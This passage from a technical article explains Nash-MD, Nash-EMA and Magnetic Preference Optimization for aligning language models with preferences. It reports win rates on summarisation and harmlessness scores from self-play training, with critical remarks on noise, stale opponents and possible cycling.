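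The second algorithm, Nash-EMA, is inspired by fictitious play. The opponent is a network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the model's past weights. Averaging the weights only approximates a mixture of past policies, but it requires storing just one extra copy of the model.

They tested both on summarising Reddit posts. Each model trained for 10,000 steps, and a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pairing. These are the win rates against a model trained with ordinary RLHF, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points:

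| Opponent during training | Last iterate | Averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model (self-play) | 48.9% | |
| Nash-MD, 12.5% reference | 59.8% | |
| Nash-MD, 25% reference | 51.9% | |
| Nash-MD, 37.5% reference | 56.1% | |
| Nash-MD, 50% reference | 50.1% | |
| Nash-MD, 75% reference | 28.4% | |
| Reference only | 14.8% | |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.999 | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.9995 | 32.0% | 51.0% |

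Mixing a small share of the reference policy into the opponent seems to help. But the results for 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% fluctuate by more than the judging error, so separate training runs probably differ by several points, and the best result may be partly luck. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, and they say they aimed to illustrate the approach, not to show that it beats RLHF.

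Nash-EMA did worse than the better Nash-MD models. Munos and colleagues suggest that averaged weights may be a poor approximation to a mixture of policies here. Another explanation is that the opponent was out of date, since a model that trains against an old opponent can overfit to that opponent's weaknesses. With β = 0.9995, the opponent lags about 2,000 steps behind, a fifth of the run. In the table, the last iterate gets worse as the opponent gets older, from self-play through the two EMAs to the fixed reference.

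With β = 0.9995, the averaged weights were the better policy to deploy, beating the last iterate of their own run 65.9% of the time. This suggests that they approximate a useful policy. With β = 0.999, the two were about equal.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

A fixed reference gives the wrong equilibrium, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same remedy as DeepNash. It applies magnetic mirror descent to language models and replaces the reference with the current model at regular intervals. While the reference stays fixed, the KL divergence from the temporary equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηλ per step. The advertised exponential rate applies only to this phase. The references then converge to the original equilibrium, but as in Perolat's 2020 theorem, the result gives no rate. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) aims at the same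 equilibrium, but Wang and colleagues point out that its guarantee covers only the average iterate.

The algorithm they run differs from the one they analyse. The theorem has both players updating together, whereas in practice they freeze the opponent as well as the reference and replace both at the same moment. Between replacements, the model is then simply finding the best response to a fixed opponent, minus a penalty. With exact updates, the result is

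new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(c·P(y)),

where P(y) is the chance that y beats the frozen model and c is at most 1/λ. This is multiplicative weights in self-play, the very kind of update whose last iterate cycles. On rock-paper-scissors, the KL divergence from the equilibrium grows at every replacement. Freezing only the reference, and letting the model play against its current self, would match the theorem without needing another copy.

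Their experiments didn't test for cycling. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for three rounds on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the responses (lower is safer), and GPT-4o compared them with those of the starting model:

| Model | Harm score, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harm score, HH-Harmless | Preferred to the starting model | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
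| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | | |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 26.5% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 10.9% |
| Same prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 54.2% |

Replacing the opponent clearly helps, since the model without self-play was trained on as many prompts and ended up near the level of round 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to a fixed opponent, which fits the results for old opponents in the summarisation experiment. In a separate test, keeping the reference fixed also did worse than updating it. But if people mostly agree about which answers are safer, we would expect steady improvement over three rounds, and there would be no cycle to damp.

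Gains in general ability were much smaller. Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B's average score across six benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95, but its score on one of them, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 42.32 to 40.87.
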